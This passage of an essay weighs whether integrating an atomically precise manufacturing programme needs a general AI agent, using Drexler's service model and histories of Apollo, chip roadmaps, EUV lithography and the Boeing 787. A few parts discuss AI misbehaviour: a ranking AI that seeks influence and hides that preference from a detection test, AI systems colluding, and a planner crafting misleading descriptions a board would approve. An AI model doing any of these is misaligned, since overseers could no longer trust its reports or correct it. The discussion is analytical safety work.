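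Few companies seem to rely on methods that divide the decisions among teams. *DistributedDesignOptimizer* (Ellmaier, de Wit and colleagues, 2026), co-written by engineers at the car maker BMW, reports that even the most promising of these methods are not widely used in engineering organisations. It attributes this to a lack of suitable software and offers its own. That explanation may be right, but companies may also have found it easier to let engineers negotiate with one another.

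Missing models are a more serious obstacle for a new technology. In a thesis on aircraft design, van Gent (2019) observes that unconventional aircraft are harder to design than the familiar tube with wings, because engineers have less empirical knowledge of them and their components are usually more tightly integrated. Atomically precise manufacturing would have both problems to a greater degree. For example, nobody has built the positioning arm it would use, so engineers have no measurements of how the arm's stiffness changes with the number of its subunits.

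Failing to list an important variable is worse than lacking a model. When a model is missing, the team can see the gap and try to fill it by experiment. But if magnesium concentration appears only among the frame team's private variables, the coordinator can report that the designs agree perfectly even though the parts will clump on contact. The same procedure could have prevented this failure if somebody had made magnesium concentration a shared variable. To suggest that, a person or an AI would have needed to know something about both DNA frames and charged blocks. Researchers have studied how much knowledge of this kind firms need when they integrate other companies' parts.

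### Using AI to write the problem down

Language models can do some of the work that comes before the calculation. In *Agentic Optimization*, Mashak and Schrum (2026) had five language models read plain-language descriptions of design problems, then choose and set up a search algorithm for each. The problems were four engineering benchmarks and fitting molecules to a target from the virus that causes COVID-19. The results depended strongly on the model, but even the weakest model did better overall than three of the four standard approaches tested. Because a new problem has no record of which algorithm works best on it, the models drew on general knowledge from their training.

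*A Multidisciplinary Design and Optimization (MDO) Agent Driven by Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that starts earlier, from a person's loosely worded request. It turns the request into a structured design, builds a 3D model, and uses engineering software to test and improve it. The paper calls the process semi-automated and demonstrates it on mechanical parts such as a heat sink.

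Both papers call their systems agents, but the label fits less well in the stricter sense, because a person supplies the problem and the work ends with a design. The systems are better evidence that broad knowledge helps in setting up a problem than that the work must be open-ended, because neither test required the AI to notice, years into a project, that the original problem had left something out.

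### Whether an AI that ranks the ways out is an agent

Suppose the managers of the arm project ask an AI only to rank their options. They have ruled out cooling and a lower yield. Improving the assembly would take eight months and has a 60 per cent chance of success. The two-column design would take six months and has a 50 per cent chance. The managers can try only one option at a time.

With 14 months left, they could try both, and the chance that at least one works is 80 per cent in either order. Starting with the columns takes 6 + 0.5 × 8 = 10 months on average, and starting with the assembly takes 8 + 0.4 × 6 = 10.4, so they should start with the columns. With only 12 months left, they have time for just one attempt, and improving the assembly is the better choice.

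A good ranking therefore depends on the deadline, which is unrelated to mechanics or chemistry. Estimating the chances of success would require broad scientific knowledge, and estimating the delays might require knowing how quickly the teams and their suppliers work. The managers could supply much of this information in their request, or the AI could already have it. In either case, the AI is a tool, however much it knows, because it returns a list and stops.

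If the managers always accepted the AI's first choice, their approval would be a formality, but that would not give the AI an objective of its own that lasts from one ranking to the next.

The case is less clear if the AI also has to find the options. Managers can check a list of four ways to resolve a conflict with a chemist's help and some arithmetic. But if an AI searched for any possible way to get an arm under 0.03 nanometres, Yudkowsky's worry about powerful searches would apply, even though the AI only returned a list.

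A programme could also look for signs that a ranking AI had acquired a lasting aim. The managers could give it two options that were equal in cost, delay and chance of success, but tell it that the first would require 40 more consultations with it and the second only five. They could then repeat the request with the numbers swapped. An AI that judged only the arm should not consistently prefer the option with more consultations. If it did, the managers would have reason to suspect that it was ranking the options partly by how much influence they would give it. A clever enough agent might recognise the test and hide its preference, so passing the test would be weaker evidence than failing it.

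## How much an integrator must know about the world

An AI that ranks the ways to save a positioning arm has to know some mechanics and chemistry, and it will do better if it also knows how quickly suppliers deliver. This need for broad understanding is one of Ngo's reasons for expecting a general AI agent to serve as the integrator. Drexler rejects the inference, arguing in section 21 of *Reframing Superintelligence* that a system can know about almost everything and still do only one bounded task, such as translation.

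### What a translator has to know

To translate as well as a person in every field, software would need to understand human motivations, cultural references, sport, technical subjects and much more. Drexler expects developers to keep adding such knowledge because it improves the translations. However much the system knows, it still only takes in one piece of text and returns another, and it does not pursue further goals such as getting a novel published.

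His evidence comes from Google's translation systems of 2016. One system, trained on tens of millions of sentence pairs, approached the quality of an average human translator. Another network, trained on twelve language pairs, came reasonably close to the best single-pair systems, though it was no larger than the network for one pair. Inside this network, sentences with the same meaning produced similar patterns of numbers whatever their language. It had apparently learned something about meaning that did not depend on any particular language, but all it did was translate.

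Developers can limit an AI system by restricting what it knows, or they can train it for one task and let it learn whatever helps. Drexler thinks both methods can contribute to safety, but translation relies only on the second. Developers don't need to define the translation task formally, because the training examples and scoring convey it.

### From a sentence to a programme

A single question about the molecular programme, such as which remedy to try when the building blocks clump, fits this pattern well. It is harder to see how developers would train a system to direct the whole programme, because they would have no finished programmes to train it on, whereas Google had millions of finished translations. They could train the system to imitate good managers' answers to separate questions, and the result might be as bounded as a translator. Or they could reward it for how simulated programmes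 turned out years later. Drexler observes that training for a specific task tends to keep a system focused on that task, but this is little reassurance if the task is to bring about a distant outcome.

The two jobs also need different information. A translator can do most of its work with general knowledge and the source text. An integrator needs current news about a particular programme, such as that the catalyst team has lost its best chemist or that the funder's board is divided. To stop AI systems from colluding, Drexler recommends giving each one the information relevant to its task and usually leaving out its general circumstances. That is easy with a translator, but the general circumstances are a large part of what an integrator has to weigh.

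Drexler calls it an open question how many tasks resemble translation. He expects broad knowledge to be harmless in itself when a system uses it to engineer a city's transport, but warns that similar understanding could create enormous risks in an autonomous corporation that pursued profit without constraint. Diagnosing the clumped blocks is more like the transport problem. Controlling the budget and deciding for years what to do next is more like running the corporation, although a programme has a narrower purpose than profit. The translation example shows that a system can have broad knowledge without being an agent, but not that every job needing such knowledge will stay bounded.

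### Aircraft engine makers and the parts they buy

Aircraft engine makers buy components for their engines' control systems from other companies. Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt (2001), in *Knowledge specialization, organizational coupling, and the boundaries of the firm*, analysed how these control systems developed and concluded that firms need to know more than they make. This suggests that an integrator needs to know more about each component than how to connect it.

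They give two reasons for a firm to know more than it makes. The technologies inside a product improve at different speeds, which puts its parts out of balance, and the parts can affect one another in ways nobody predicted. A firm with this extra knowledge can deal with both problems while leaving most of the production to specialists. Prencipe (2000), in *Breadth and depth of technological capabilities in CoPS*, used qualitative and quantitative data on the same kind of system to measure what engine makers knew. The engine makers understood the inner workings of bought-in components as well as the overall architecture, because they had to specify, test and integrate what the suppliers made.

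The parts of a product can improve at different rates. Brusoni and Prencipe's *Managing Knowledge in Loosely Coupled Networks* (2001) gives the example of a laptop with more than enough computing power for a flight to the Moon but a battery that barely lasts across the Atlantic. A molecular programme could have the same problem if AI services produced new protein frames every week while the chemistry of the motor took years to improve. Its integrator would have to know enough about both to judge whether to redesign the frame around the old motor or wait for a better one.

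The same paper retells a case from the disk drive industry that comes closer to a test. When drive parts were standardised, Fujitsu and its competitors all relied heavily on outside suppliers, but only Fujitsu kept up its own research on components, materials and whole systems. Then a new kind of magnetic head made the parts depend closely on one another again, and Fujitsu managed the change best. This is only one case, and Fujitsu may have had other advantages, but it suggests that a firm that stops learning about the parts it buys may do well for years and then struggle when the technology changes.

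Brusoni and colleagues linked the arrival of digital aircraft engine controls in the early 1980s to looser ties between the organisations involved. *Technological Change from Analog to Digital* (Mukai, 2014) disputes part of this history, arguing that digital technology had arrived gradually during the supposedly analogue period and that engines and control systems took turns to improve. If Mukai is right, Brusoni and colleagues' explanation for the looser ties is probably wrong. The objection does not show that engine makers could have managed without understanding the parts they bought.

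In *Exploring the Miracle*, Acha, Brusoni and Prencipe used patents to trace the fields of knowledge behind airframes and aircraft instruments. They, too, concluded that the firms acting as integrators need the broadest knowledge of all. But because patents record technical inventions, they can show that an integrator knows about both metals and electronics, but almost nothing about how well it understands pilots, airlines or safety regulators.

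### Knowing the parts and missing the connections

An integrator can also know every component well and still fail. In *Architectural Innovation*, Henderson and Clark (1990) studied companies that made photolithographic aligners, machines that transfer circuit patterns onto silicon wafers by shining light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating. Henderson and Clark collected the costs and sales of every product development project in the industry from 1962 to 1986. They also interviewed more than a hundred people, wrote histories, and sent these to the participants for correction.

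The basic kinds of component hardly changed over those years, but the way they fitted together changed four times. Each time, a newcomer replaced the leading company. The table gives shares of total sales up to 1986.

| Type of aligner | Leading company | Its share of this type | Its share of the next type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | Cobilt | 44% | Under 1% |
| Proximity | Canon | 67% | 21% |
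| Scanning projection | Perkin-Elmer | 78% | 10% |
| First-generation stepper | GCA | 55% | 12% |

Kasper Instruments, which had about half the market for contact aligners in 1973, shows how this happened. In a contact aligner, the mask touches the wafer during exposure. A mechanism separates them only while the operator lines them up, so its accuracy matters little. A proximity aligner holds the mask slightly above the wafer to avoid damaging either. The same mechanism must keep the gap precise and the mask exactly parallel to the wafer, and its ability to do so depends on how it fits with the rest of the machine.

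Kasper modified its old mechanism slightly and sold the result as a proximity aligner. When customers complained about accuracy, the company blamed their mistakes in processing the wafers, because such mistakes had caused most of the trouble with contact aligners. Its engineers then examined Canon's much better machine and called it a copy of their own, because they judged it by criteria developed for contact aligners, which gave no weight to the redesigned mechanism. Kasper left the industry in 1981.

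GCA later made a similar mistake about Nikon's stepper. GCA had organised its engineers by component, so few were responsible for understanding how the components interacted. Perkin-Elmer's engineers correctly forecast how individual components would improve but did not foresee the combined effect of those improvements.

This history needs careful reading because Clark had developed the idea of architectural innovation before the study began, and he and Henderson chose the industry partly because it offered several examples. Kasper also had manufacturing problems and frequent changes of senior management. But the failures happened in several companies, and the mistake about Canon's machine is hard to explain by bad management alone.

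Kasper's engineers had all the ordinary human knowledge of the world, but they still failed because they lacked technical knowledge about one mechanism and its connections to the others. A domain-restricted AI could have that knowledge, and it might search for unexpected connections more thoroughly than people do. For example, a machine with 12 components has 66 pairs. If an engineer lists ten ways any pair might interfere, such as through heat, charge or dissolved salt, an AI can check all 660 possibilities as a bounded task. This check would have caught the magnesium problem if salt had been on the list. An AI that kept using the old list after the architecture changed would repeat Kasper's mistake.

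But one of Henderson and Clark's introductory cases also involves customers. In the mid-1950s, RCA's engineers built a prototype portable transistor radio. The company understood all the parts but saw little reason to pursue a product that seemed inferior. Sony used technology licensed from RCA to enter the American market with small radios, and RCA never caught up. Henderson and Clark treat this as a change in architecture. RCA surely also misjudged what people would buy, and more knowledge of circuits would not have corrected that.

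### What the integrator of a molecular programme must know

An integrator for atomically precise manufacturing would need the same mixture of technical and human knowledge. The table sorts this knowledge and compares it with what domain-restricted AI, which has no models of human beings or of itself, could have.

| Subject | What the integrator must know | What domain-restricted AI could hold |
|---|---|---|
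| Physics and chemistry | How salt, heat, charge and stiffness affect each component and the links between them | All of it |
| Laboratories, suppliers and costs | How often instruments fail, what materials cost, how long each team needs, and whose estimates to trust | Prices, capacities and failure rates, but not the reasons why people miss deadlines or shade their reports |
| Users, regulators and hazards | What customers will accept, what the law permits, who could misuse the product and what would alarm the public | Toxicity, flammability and numerical limits that people supply, but little else |

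Hazards are hard to classify. Predicting whether a molecule will damage the liver requires a model of the human body, which would hardly help an AI manipulate anyone. Predicting whether a thief could sell it requires a model of what people want and do. The purpose of the restriction suggests allowing the first prediction and forbidding the second.

Knowledge of laboratories and suppliers could gradually weaken the restriction without anyone noticing. Suppose the catalyst team says it needs six months, and its past projects have overrun by 40 per cent on average. A restricted AI can do the multiplication and plan for 8.4 months. Given thousands of project records, it might also learn that teams promise more just before funding reviews and report bad news just after them. That would improve its forecasts, but it would also give the AI the beginnings of a model of how people behave under pressure,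 even though nobody had taught it psychology.

An integrator with all three kinds of knowledge could still pose no danger from agency. It might answer one question at a time, keep no objective and retain nothing between requests. But it would break the domain restriction, because its knowledge would include what the funder fears and how the regulator is likely to react. Drexler's translator, his main example of safe broad knowledge, needs knowledge of human motivations, so no domain restriction would allow it either.

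### Models of human approval

Drexler can accept this, because he wants some AI systems to learn about people. He proposes that developers train models to predict what people would approve or disapprove of, using news, history, fiction, law, video and social media. Members of the public could try to fool such a model with difficult cases, and developers would train it on its mistakes. In his account of AI design services, models of human concerns and approval would supplement direct human oversight.

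These models would judge events without predicting them. For instance, one might classify a solvent leak as something a laboratory's neighbours would object to, without being able to predict whether the pipes will leak. Drexler accepts that they could therefore miss the unintended effects of a plan. He also thinks that criteria for approval may be fairly simple for a self-driving car but intractable for tasks with broad effects on human affairs.

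Such a model would be particularly useful for deciding when to ask a person. Drexler expects predictions of people's concerns to be more reliable than predictions of their approval. If the model predicts concern but can't confidently predict approval, the system can stop and seek advice. Suppose a design involves 400 choices, of which eight would matter to people outside the laboratory. A model that flags 90 per cent of those eight and 5 per cent of the rest would send people about 27 questions and miss about one important choice. Without the model, people would have to review all 400 choices or rely on a list of sensitive subjects written beforehand.

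Domain-restricted AI would have to give up this knowledge of people, because its safety is supposed to come from not having it. Drexler's design service, by contrast, would be safer partly because it understood people. Someone who uses his arguments to defend a molecular programme can therefore claim that an integrator may know a great deal without being an agent, but cannot also rely on domain restriction to make that integrator safe. Losing that protection matters because a model that can predict what a board will approve would also help a badly trained planner find a misleading description that the board would accept.

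### Passing down technical requirements

One fix would be to give the AI only technical requirements, written by people who know about users, regulators and misuse. These people would translate the funder's wish for a reliable product into a maximum error rate, and a regulator's worry about escaped devices into a requirement that the machine stop working without a chemical that the laboratory supplies.

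Drexler offers some support for the arrangement. He says that people may slow research down if they participate in each step, but need not if they set its objectives and monitor it from outside. However, he applies this to basic research on AI methods. He expects many applications that directly affect the world to need extensive human involvement, and a molecular factory would certainly affect the world directly.

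A requirement also conveys less than the reasons behind it. Suppose the cost of a machine, in millions of pounds, is

*C* = 2 + 6/*e*,

where *e* is the permitted number of errors per million placements. The managers ask for at most one error, and the AI returns a design that costs £8 million. They never learn that allowing 1.5 errors would have cut the cost to £6 million. The AI had no reason to mention it, since it did not know that the customer would barely notice the difference.

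This loss is fairly easy to reduce. The managers can ask for the cost of several error rates instead of one, and choose among them using what they know about the customer. If there are many requirements, the AI could report how much each one adds to the cost, so that people would know which to reconsider. The AI would still not need to know anything about the customer.

A requirement that nobody thought to write is more serious. In the case of the escaped devices, the AI might make them depend on a chemical that is stable, cheap and easy to dissolve, and they would stop without it, as required. But if washing-up liquid commonly contained that chemical, an escaped device could get it from household drains. A chemist would probably notice this from everyday experience. The AI would have information about the molecule's properties but perhaps not about where people use it, and the people who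 wrote the requirement might never check which chemical it chose.

The programme could add a separate screening service that knows about people and everyday products but cannot design molecules. It would read each finished design, flag possible concerns and do nothing else. This would keep the designer ignorant of people, although the programme would then contain another AI that knows about them. Developers would have to avoid training the designer on the screening service's verdicts, because the designer could gradually learn from them what people object to.

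The repair therefore seems workable for designing components, with people and perhaps a screening service checking the results. But it does not produce a domain-restricted integrator, because the people who turn the funder's wishes into error rates, and decide which of them to relax, do much of the integration themselves.

### General-purpose models and narrow services

When Drexler published his report in January 2019, it was easier to imagine that AI services would have narrow knowledge. More than four years later, in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, Matthew Barnett wrote that he had generally understood the report to mean that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy, though he granted that Drexler may not have intended this. Barnett thinks the report neglected foundation models, which developers train once on a large and varied body of data and then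 adapt to many tasks.

Barnett does not blame Drexler for the omission. The report came out only months after researchers had popularised adapting language models through further training, and shortly before OpenAI published its work on GPT-2. Barnett also credits Drexler with foreseeing millions of AI systems instead of one huge system acting as a unit. He thinks the model needs an update, but that its core may well survive. In his own review four years after the report, Drexler similarly finds that his abstract account fits the new situation quite well, even though language models turned out very different from anything he had expected.

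Section 21 supports him on this point, because its argument doesn't depend on services having little knowledge. Drexler expected the parts of a translation system to share knowledge freely. A part that handled chemistry textbooks would benefit from what another had learned about mathematics, and one that handled the history of chemistry would need knowledge of both chemistry and history. He thought developers would divide the system into parts loosely and for efficiency, without trying to limit what any part could do.

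Foundation models make domain restriction much harder. If developers trained every service from scratch, they could keep information about people out of a catalyst-design service by training it only on chemistry. A service adapted from a general language model has already been trained on novels, court cases and internet arguments, so it breaks the restriction before it is used to integrate anything. Training it to answer only questions about catalysts narrows its task but doesn't remove that knowledge.

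AlphaFold, which learned from data about proteins, shows that developers can still build some design services the older way, by training on data from one field. An integrator would be harder to build this way because much of what it needs to know is in ordinary writing. Even scientific papers contain information about people, because researchers defend their methods, criticise rivals and explain what they hoped to find. If developers removed the prose and kept only the tables of measurements, they would lose most explanations of why experiments failed, which an integrator would need when dealing with clumped blocks in year three.

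## What human-run engineering programmes show

People carry the explanations an integrator needs in their heads as well as in their papers, and no one person has to know them all. Drexler's comparison between open agencies and human institutions relies on this. The Apollo programme, the semiconductor industry and Boeing's 787 airliner each combined thousands of parts from many organisations, and each assigned the work of integration differently. Atomically precise manufacturing has had its own roadmap since 2007, but nobody carried it out as a whole.

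### Four ways to reach the Moon

In May 1961 President Kennedy committed the United States to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. NASA had not yet decided how to do it. It considered four plans, and the size of the rocket, the number of vehicles and the division of work among its research centres all depended on which one it chose.

| Plan | How it would work | Who studied or favoured it | Main difficulty |
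|---|---|---|---|
| Direct ascent | One giant rocket sends the whole spacecraft to the lunar surface and back | NASA headquarters | The rocket would take too long to develop |
| Earth-orbit rendezvous | Several launches, with assembly or refuelling in orbit around the Earth | Marshall Space Flight Center | The crew would have to land a very large spacecraft |
| Lunar-surface rendezvous | The crew lands near a tanker and takes on fuel for the journey home | Jet Propulsion Laboratory | The crew's return depends on refuelling on the Moon |
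| Lunar-orbit rendezvous | A small lander goes down while the main craft waits in orbit around the Moon | Langley Research Center, later the Houston centre | If the two craft failed to meet again, nobody could rescue the crew |

The centres also had a stake in the decision. Marshall, under the rocket designer Wernher von Braun, built the Saturn rockets, and Earth-orbit rendezvous would have used more of them. American Spacecraft's *Contending Modes* records that in January 1961, four months before Kennedy's speech, Marshall awarded 14 contracts for studies of expeditions from Earth orbit.

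The case for lunar-orbit rendezvous came from a simple calculation. A spacecraft that lands on the Moon with its heat shield and its fuel for the journey home has to carry that weight down and lift it off again. According to *Enchanted Rendezvous* (Hansen, 1995), the Langley engineer William Michael estimated in early 1960 that leaving this equipment in lunar orbit could save half or more of the mission's total weight.

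His colleague John Houbolt spent most of 1961 trying to get NASA to consider the idea. One committee rejected it. The next had been told to study Earth-orbit rendezvous, and its chairman would not let Houbolt, who was a member, discuss the alternative. In November Houbolt wrote directly to Robert Seamans, NASA's second most senior official, to complain about "arbitrarily set up ground rules". He feared he might lose his job over the letter. Seamans passed it on, and the official in charge of human spaceflight showed it to Joseph Shea, the systems engineer who would run the comparison of the plans.

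The committee searched carefully among the options it had, but somebody had already excluded the best one. A design program that leaves magnesium out of its shared variables makes a similar mistake, and so would an AI planner that answers only the question put to it. A programme could guard against this by using a separate service to identify which options the question rules out, but somebody would then have to take the answer seriously, which NASA's managers were slow to do.

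The influence of Houbolt's letter is still disputed. Robert Gilruth, who led the spacecraft group that moved to Houston, thought NASA would have chosen the plan without it. Hansen finds that less involved witnesses, including Seamans, tended to support Houbolt.

### Making rival centres agree

Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo*, an online edition of NASA's official history of the spacecraft, follows the decision through the first half of 1962. Shea had to recommend a plan and use the comparison to make Houston and Marshall work together better. He found that Houston's engineers liked lunar-orbit rendezvous but had underestimated the weights involved, while Marshall's had not studied it properly. So he held a series of meetings at which each side had to listen to the other's case.

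Headquarters also paid for its own study, because it expected a contract run by one of the centres to be less objective. Houston had set a target of 9,000 kilograms for the lunar lander. The contractor, Chance Vought, estimated 13,600, and Shea used the higher figure in his comparisons. Chance Vought was not entirely neutral, since it had promoted a similar scheme to Langley two years earlier, but its estimate is more believable because the higher weight hurt its own scheme.

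Because the type of rendezvous was still undecided, the company building the main spacecraft had to design part of it to suit either type, which added weight and complexity.

By May, Shea was convinced that lunar-orbit rendezvous was best. But Marshall would lose a good deal of work if NASA chose it, and von Braun was worried about his staff. Shea suggested that Marshall might take on lunar bases and roving vehicles. On 7 June, after his own engineers had spent six hours presenting the case for Earth-orbit rendezvous, von Braun announced that Marshall would support lunar-orbit rendezvous.

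His technical reasons were that a separate lander would simplify the design of the craft that had to survive re-entry, and that the plan offered the best chance of meeting Kennedy's deadline. He also said it had the "cleanest managerial interfaces", meaning that the centres and their contractors would have less to coordinate. Ease of management was therefore one of the reasons for choosing the system architecture.

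Shea's staff estimated that the plan would cost $9.2 billion, against $10.6 billion for the main alternatives, and would put people on the Moon six to eight months sooner. The council of managers responsible for human spaceflight agreed to it unanimously on 22 June. NASA announced the choice on 11 July, but the President's science advisers kept contesting it, according to Apollo Explorer's history.

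The decision came more than 13 months after Kennedy's speech, about an eighth of the time he had allowed for the whole project. Seamans had long preferred lunar-orbit rendezvous but would not force it on the centres. A planner with the authority to impose its choice might have saved months, but only if it chose well. If NASA had decided in the summer of 1961, it would probably have picked Earth-orbit rendezvous, which its committee recommended that August. George Low, a senior Apollo manager, believed that the programme would probably have failed with any of the other plans. Nobody can test that belief, but if it is roughly right, the delay was worthwhile. This fits Drexler's claim that quality matters more than speed in strategic decisions.

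The integrator in this episode also used knowledge from outside engineering. A domain-restricted AI could have found the error in Houston's weights, but it would have had no reason to consider how von Braun's staff would earn a living after the Moon landing.

### Keeping interfaces small

Once NASA had chosen an architecture, its centres and their contractors had to build parts that fitted together. Low writes in *What Made Apollo a Success?* that they made this manageable by following a rule to connect complicated pieces of hardware in as few ways as possible. Only about 100 wires joined the Saturn rocket to the Apollo spacecraft, so one person could understand all of them and work out the effect of a change on either side. Low guessed that with ten times as many wires, managing the connections would have taken a hundred or even a thousand times as many people.

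He gives no calculation, but a simple one supports the lower figure. If trouble can arise between any two wires, 100 wires make 4,950 pairs to check, and 1,000 wires make 499,500, about a hundred times as many.

This advice is harder to follow in a molecular machine, because limiting the number of joints between the frame and motor does not remove the effects of the surrounding liquid.

For the connections that remained, the centres wrote interface control documents. These were Apollo's interface specifications, and they covered physical dimensions, functions and operating procedures. Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*, a companion history of the launch site, describes how engineers agreed on them:

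1. A panel with members from the centres concerned reached technical agreement on a requirement.
2. The panel sent its proposal to a change board.
3. The board circulated a "request for impact", so that every department could report harmful effects, costs and the date by which it would need the change.
4. If nobody found a serious problem, the board told the other centres to put the document into effect.

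A similar procedure might have saved the molecular programme two years. When the frame team decided to add magnesium, a request for impact would have gone to the team designing the charged blocks, and a chemist there might well have recognised the danger. Nobody would have needed to understand both the frame and the blocks. But the frame team would have had to think the magnesium worth reporting, and the block team would have had to read the request with some care.

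The paperwork could also become unmanageable. By 1968 the backlog of documents awaiting approval worried NASA's managers. An investigation found that the launch site's documents contained irrelevant material and that processing them wasted time. The launch site took about six months to overhaul its procedures and cleared the backlog before the first crewed Apollo flight in October.

Changes to the spacecraft went through another board, which included the heads of Houston's technical divisions and the contractors' programme managers. It met 90 times between June 1967 and July 1969 and approved 1,341 of the 1,697 changes it considered. Low, who chaired it as programme manager, made the final decision on each change. The board treated every change as undesirable in principle, because earlier tests became less informative after each change. It reviewed a small piece of plastic for the astronauts'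 ballpoint pens in the same technical detail as a new hatch.

The hatch was a response to the January 1967 fire that killed three Apollo astronauts during a ground test. NASA had already used interface documents for years, and they did not prevent the fire. Low later wrote that he would change few, if any, of the board's decisions, but he was assessing his own work.

### Targets without a headquarters

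Unlike NASA, whose headquarters could settle arguments, competing chip makers had nobody who could give them orders, so they coordinated much of their research by publishing targets. Spencer and Seidel (2004), in *International Technology Roadmaps*, describe how American companies, universities and government agencies drew up a 15-year plan in 1992. Eleven working groups drafted requirements for their own parts of the manufacturing process. About 200 people then met for three days, alternating between separate and joint sessions. They settled what they could by consensus and debated the rest in the open.

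The participants used the cost of processing each square centimetre of silicon as a common measure and divided it among the groups. Lithography, which prints the circuit pattern, received 35 per cent, metal layers and etching 25 per cent, and cleaning 20 per cent, with the rest going to furnaces and measurement. The target for 1995 was $3.90, so lithography's share was about $1.37. People negotiated these targets and no company was required to meet them, whereas in collaborative optimisation a coordinating program sends each team its targets.

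The main subgoal came from extrapolation. When the groups revised the plan in 1994, they assumed that chip complexity would keep quadrupling every three years, a factor of 1,024 over 15 years. Many experts doubted this but could not agree on a slower rate, so the old rate stayed in the plan.

Producing the roadmap cost about $1 million a year. Spencer and Seidel worked for SEMATECH, a research consortium that helped to organise it, so their favourable view of it is to be expected. They concede that any roadmap is out of date as soon as it is written.

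Organisations from Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined the roadmap in 1997, and the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Issue of ITRS* records that full revisions continued in odd-numbered years until 2013. According to AAAS's *Lessons from Building a Global Technological Roadmap at the Innovation Frontier*, if chips had kept shrinking as planned, one insulating layer in the transistor would have been only 0.3 nanometres thick by 2005, the thickness of a single layer of the material. Projecting the targets forward revealed this conflict between them years before anybody built a chip that failed. Groups of universities, research consortia and chip companies spent about ten years developing a new kind of transistor.

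It is hard to say how much of the industry's success came from the roadmap. Schaller's *Technological innovation in the semiconductor industry* (2001) treats the roadmap as one important part of a wider industrial arrangement. The National Research Council's *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination* (2009) reports that technical progress sped up in the late 1990s, but competition between chip makers could also help explain that.

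### A machine that arrived 14 years late

The roadmap could list what the industry would need without specifying who would build it. By the mid-1990s, it included a forecast that chip makers would need a new kind of lithography by 2005. The eventual solution was extreme ultraviolet lithography, which uses light of a much shorter wavelength to print finer patterns. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) covers its development from the first experiments in 1981 to the first products made with it in 2019.

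Experts did not expect extreme ultraviolet lithography to succeed. A SEMATECH task force ranked it fourth among the candidates in 1997, when IBM, Canon and Nikon were all investing in rival methods. A single planner who put all the industry's money into the favourite would have funded a method that never reached mass production. Suppose each of four methods has a 30 per cent chance of working, independently of the others. Backing all four instead of one raises the chance of success from 30 per cent to 1 − 0.7<sup>4</sup>, or 76 per cent, at roughly four times the cost. A single planner could also have backed all four, but companies with different opinions did so without anyone having to decide on it.

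Someone still had to do the integration. When the US Department of Energy stopped funding its laboratories' research on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, Intel stepped in to keep the researchers together. In 1997, Intel and other chip makers formed EUV LLC, which committed $250 million to the laboratories and had them build a prototype. ASML, a Dutch toolmaker, later took over the work. It reportedly makes only about 15 per cent of each machine and relies on about 5,000 suppliers for the rest. Like the engine makers that Brusoni and colleagues studied, ASML had to understand many parts that it did not make.

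The programme badly missed its time and cost estimates. The American research effort grew from three years to six (Gwyn and Wurm, 2008, *EUV LLC*). In 2001 toolmakers quoted $15 million to $20 million for a machine that cost $120 million by 2010. The light source remained too weak for years, and in 2005 some researchers said the technology was heading for failure.

Chip makers missed the roadmap's date by 14 years but kept shrinking their circuits by finding ways to extend the older method. This was slower and more expensive. ASML estimates that the older tools need 34 lithography steps to make a type of chip that takes nine with extreme ultraviolet. In 2012, when ASML was short of money, its customers paid for more research in return for shares. VerWey puts Intel's contribution at $4 billion and those of Samsung and TSMC at $1 billion each. ASML had delegated the light source to Cymer, but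 when that component was holding up all the others, it took the work back by agreeing to buy Cymer for $2.5 billion.

Some of the obstacles were political. The US government would not let EUV LLC license its technology to Japanese toolmakers, and ASML joined only after promising to build a factory in the United States and to buy 55 per cent of its components from American suppliers. Knowledge of optics would not have helped the consortium predict the government's position, and EUV LLC's former head later wrote that failing to foresee it had prevented healthy competition among toolmakers.

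### When Boeing delegated integration

ASML bought most of its parts from suppliers but kept the job of making them work together, whereas Boeing delegated much of that job on the 787. When it launched the aircraft in 2004, Boeing asked its main suppliers to design and build whole sections and to manage the smaller suppliers beneath them. The sections were supposed to arrive nearly complete, so that Boeing could join them in a few days.

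Boeing planned the 787's first flight for 2007 and its first delivery for May 2008. It first flew in December 2009 and was first delivered in September 2011, more than three years late. Early sections reached the factory with work unfinished and parts missing, partly because of a worldwide shortage of fasteners. The flight control software was also late. In 2009 a test showed that the aircraft needed reinforcing where the wings, made by Mitsubishi, join the central box in the body, made by Fuji.

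Boeing responded by taking work back. In 2009 it bought the South Carolina factory where its supplier Vought made rear fuselage sections, and by the end of that year it also owned all of the neighbouring plant that joined the middle sections. Jim Albaugh, then head of its airliner business, admitted in 2011 that the company had spent far more on recovering than it would have by keeping the key technologies closer to home.

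Delegation explains only part of the 787's delay. The aircraft also had a new composite structure and unusual electrical systems, and a strike stopped work for about two months in 2008. Still, the case supports one of the critics' points, that good components and written specifications are not enough to produce an integrated design, and neither would a set of narrow design services be. But Boeing responded by putting more of its own people in charge of integrating the parts, and the aircraft eventually went into service.

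### The 2007 roadmap for nanosystems

Atomically precise manufacturing also had a roadmap. Battelle, a research organisation that helps run several US national laboratories, and the Foresight Nanotech Institute, which promotes the technology, published *Productive Nanosystems: A Technology Roadmap* in 2007. Drexler was one of its main contributors. The roadmap recommended research on both designed biological molecules and scanning probe microscopes, whose sharp tips can move or remove single atoms, and called for closer cooperation between the fields.

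No government adopted the roadmap as a programme. Public money went to separate projects that each covered a small part of it. DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for work on fabrication with microscope tips. Zyvex Labs in Texas learned to draw patterns on a silicon surface by removing chosen hydrogen atoms. A British grant supported a group at the University of Nottingham that hoped to assemble diamond atom by atom. The group managed to flip pairs of atoms on silicon, which was far short of its goal. The Department of Energy held the 2015 workshop where Drexler presented his box-shaped machine, and later funded projects such as the one on DNA origami tools.

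Human integrators never had a set of working parts to integrate, so this record should not be blamed on them. The main reason seems to be unsolved science. The route through proteins depended on designing them reliably, which by Drexler's own account became possible only with AI systems. Money was also scarce. The separate projects had budgets in the millions of dollars, whereas EUV LLC spent hundreds of millions on one method of printing chips. Funders who doubted the science had little reason to pay for a large programme, and without one many of the doubts remained.

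Integration may have played a smaller part. Nobody working on the nanosystems roadmap had the authority to choose between proteins and microscope tips, as NASA chose between ways of reaching the Moon. The chip makers had no such authority either, but their roadmap had an industry behind it, which the nanosystems roadmap did not. They already sold chips and would lose customers if progress stopped, so each had reasons to spend its own money on the common targets.

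### People are general agents too

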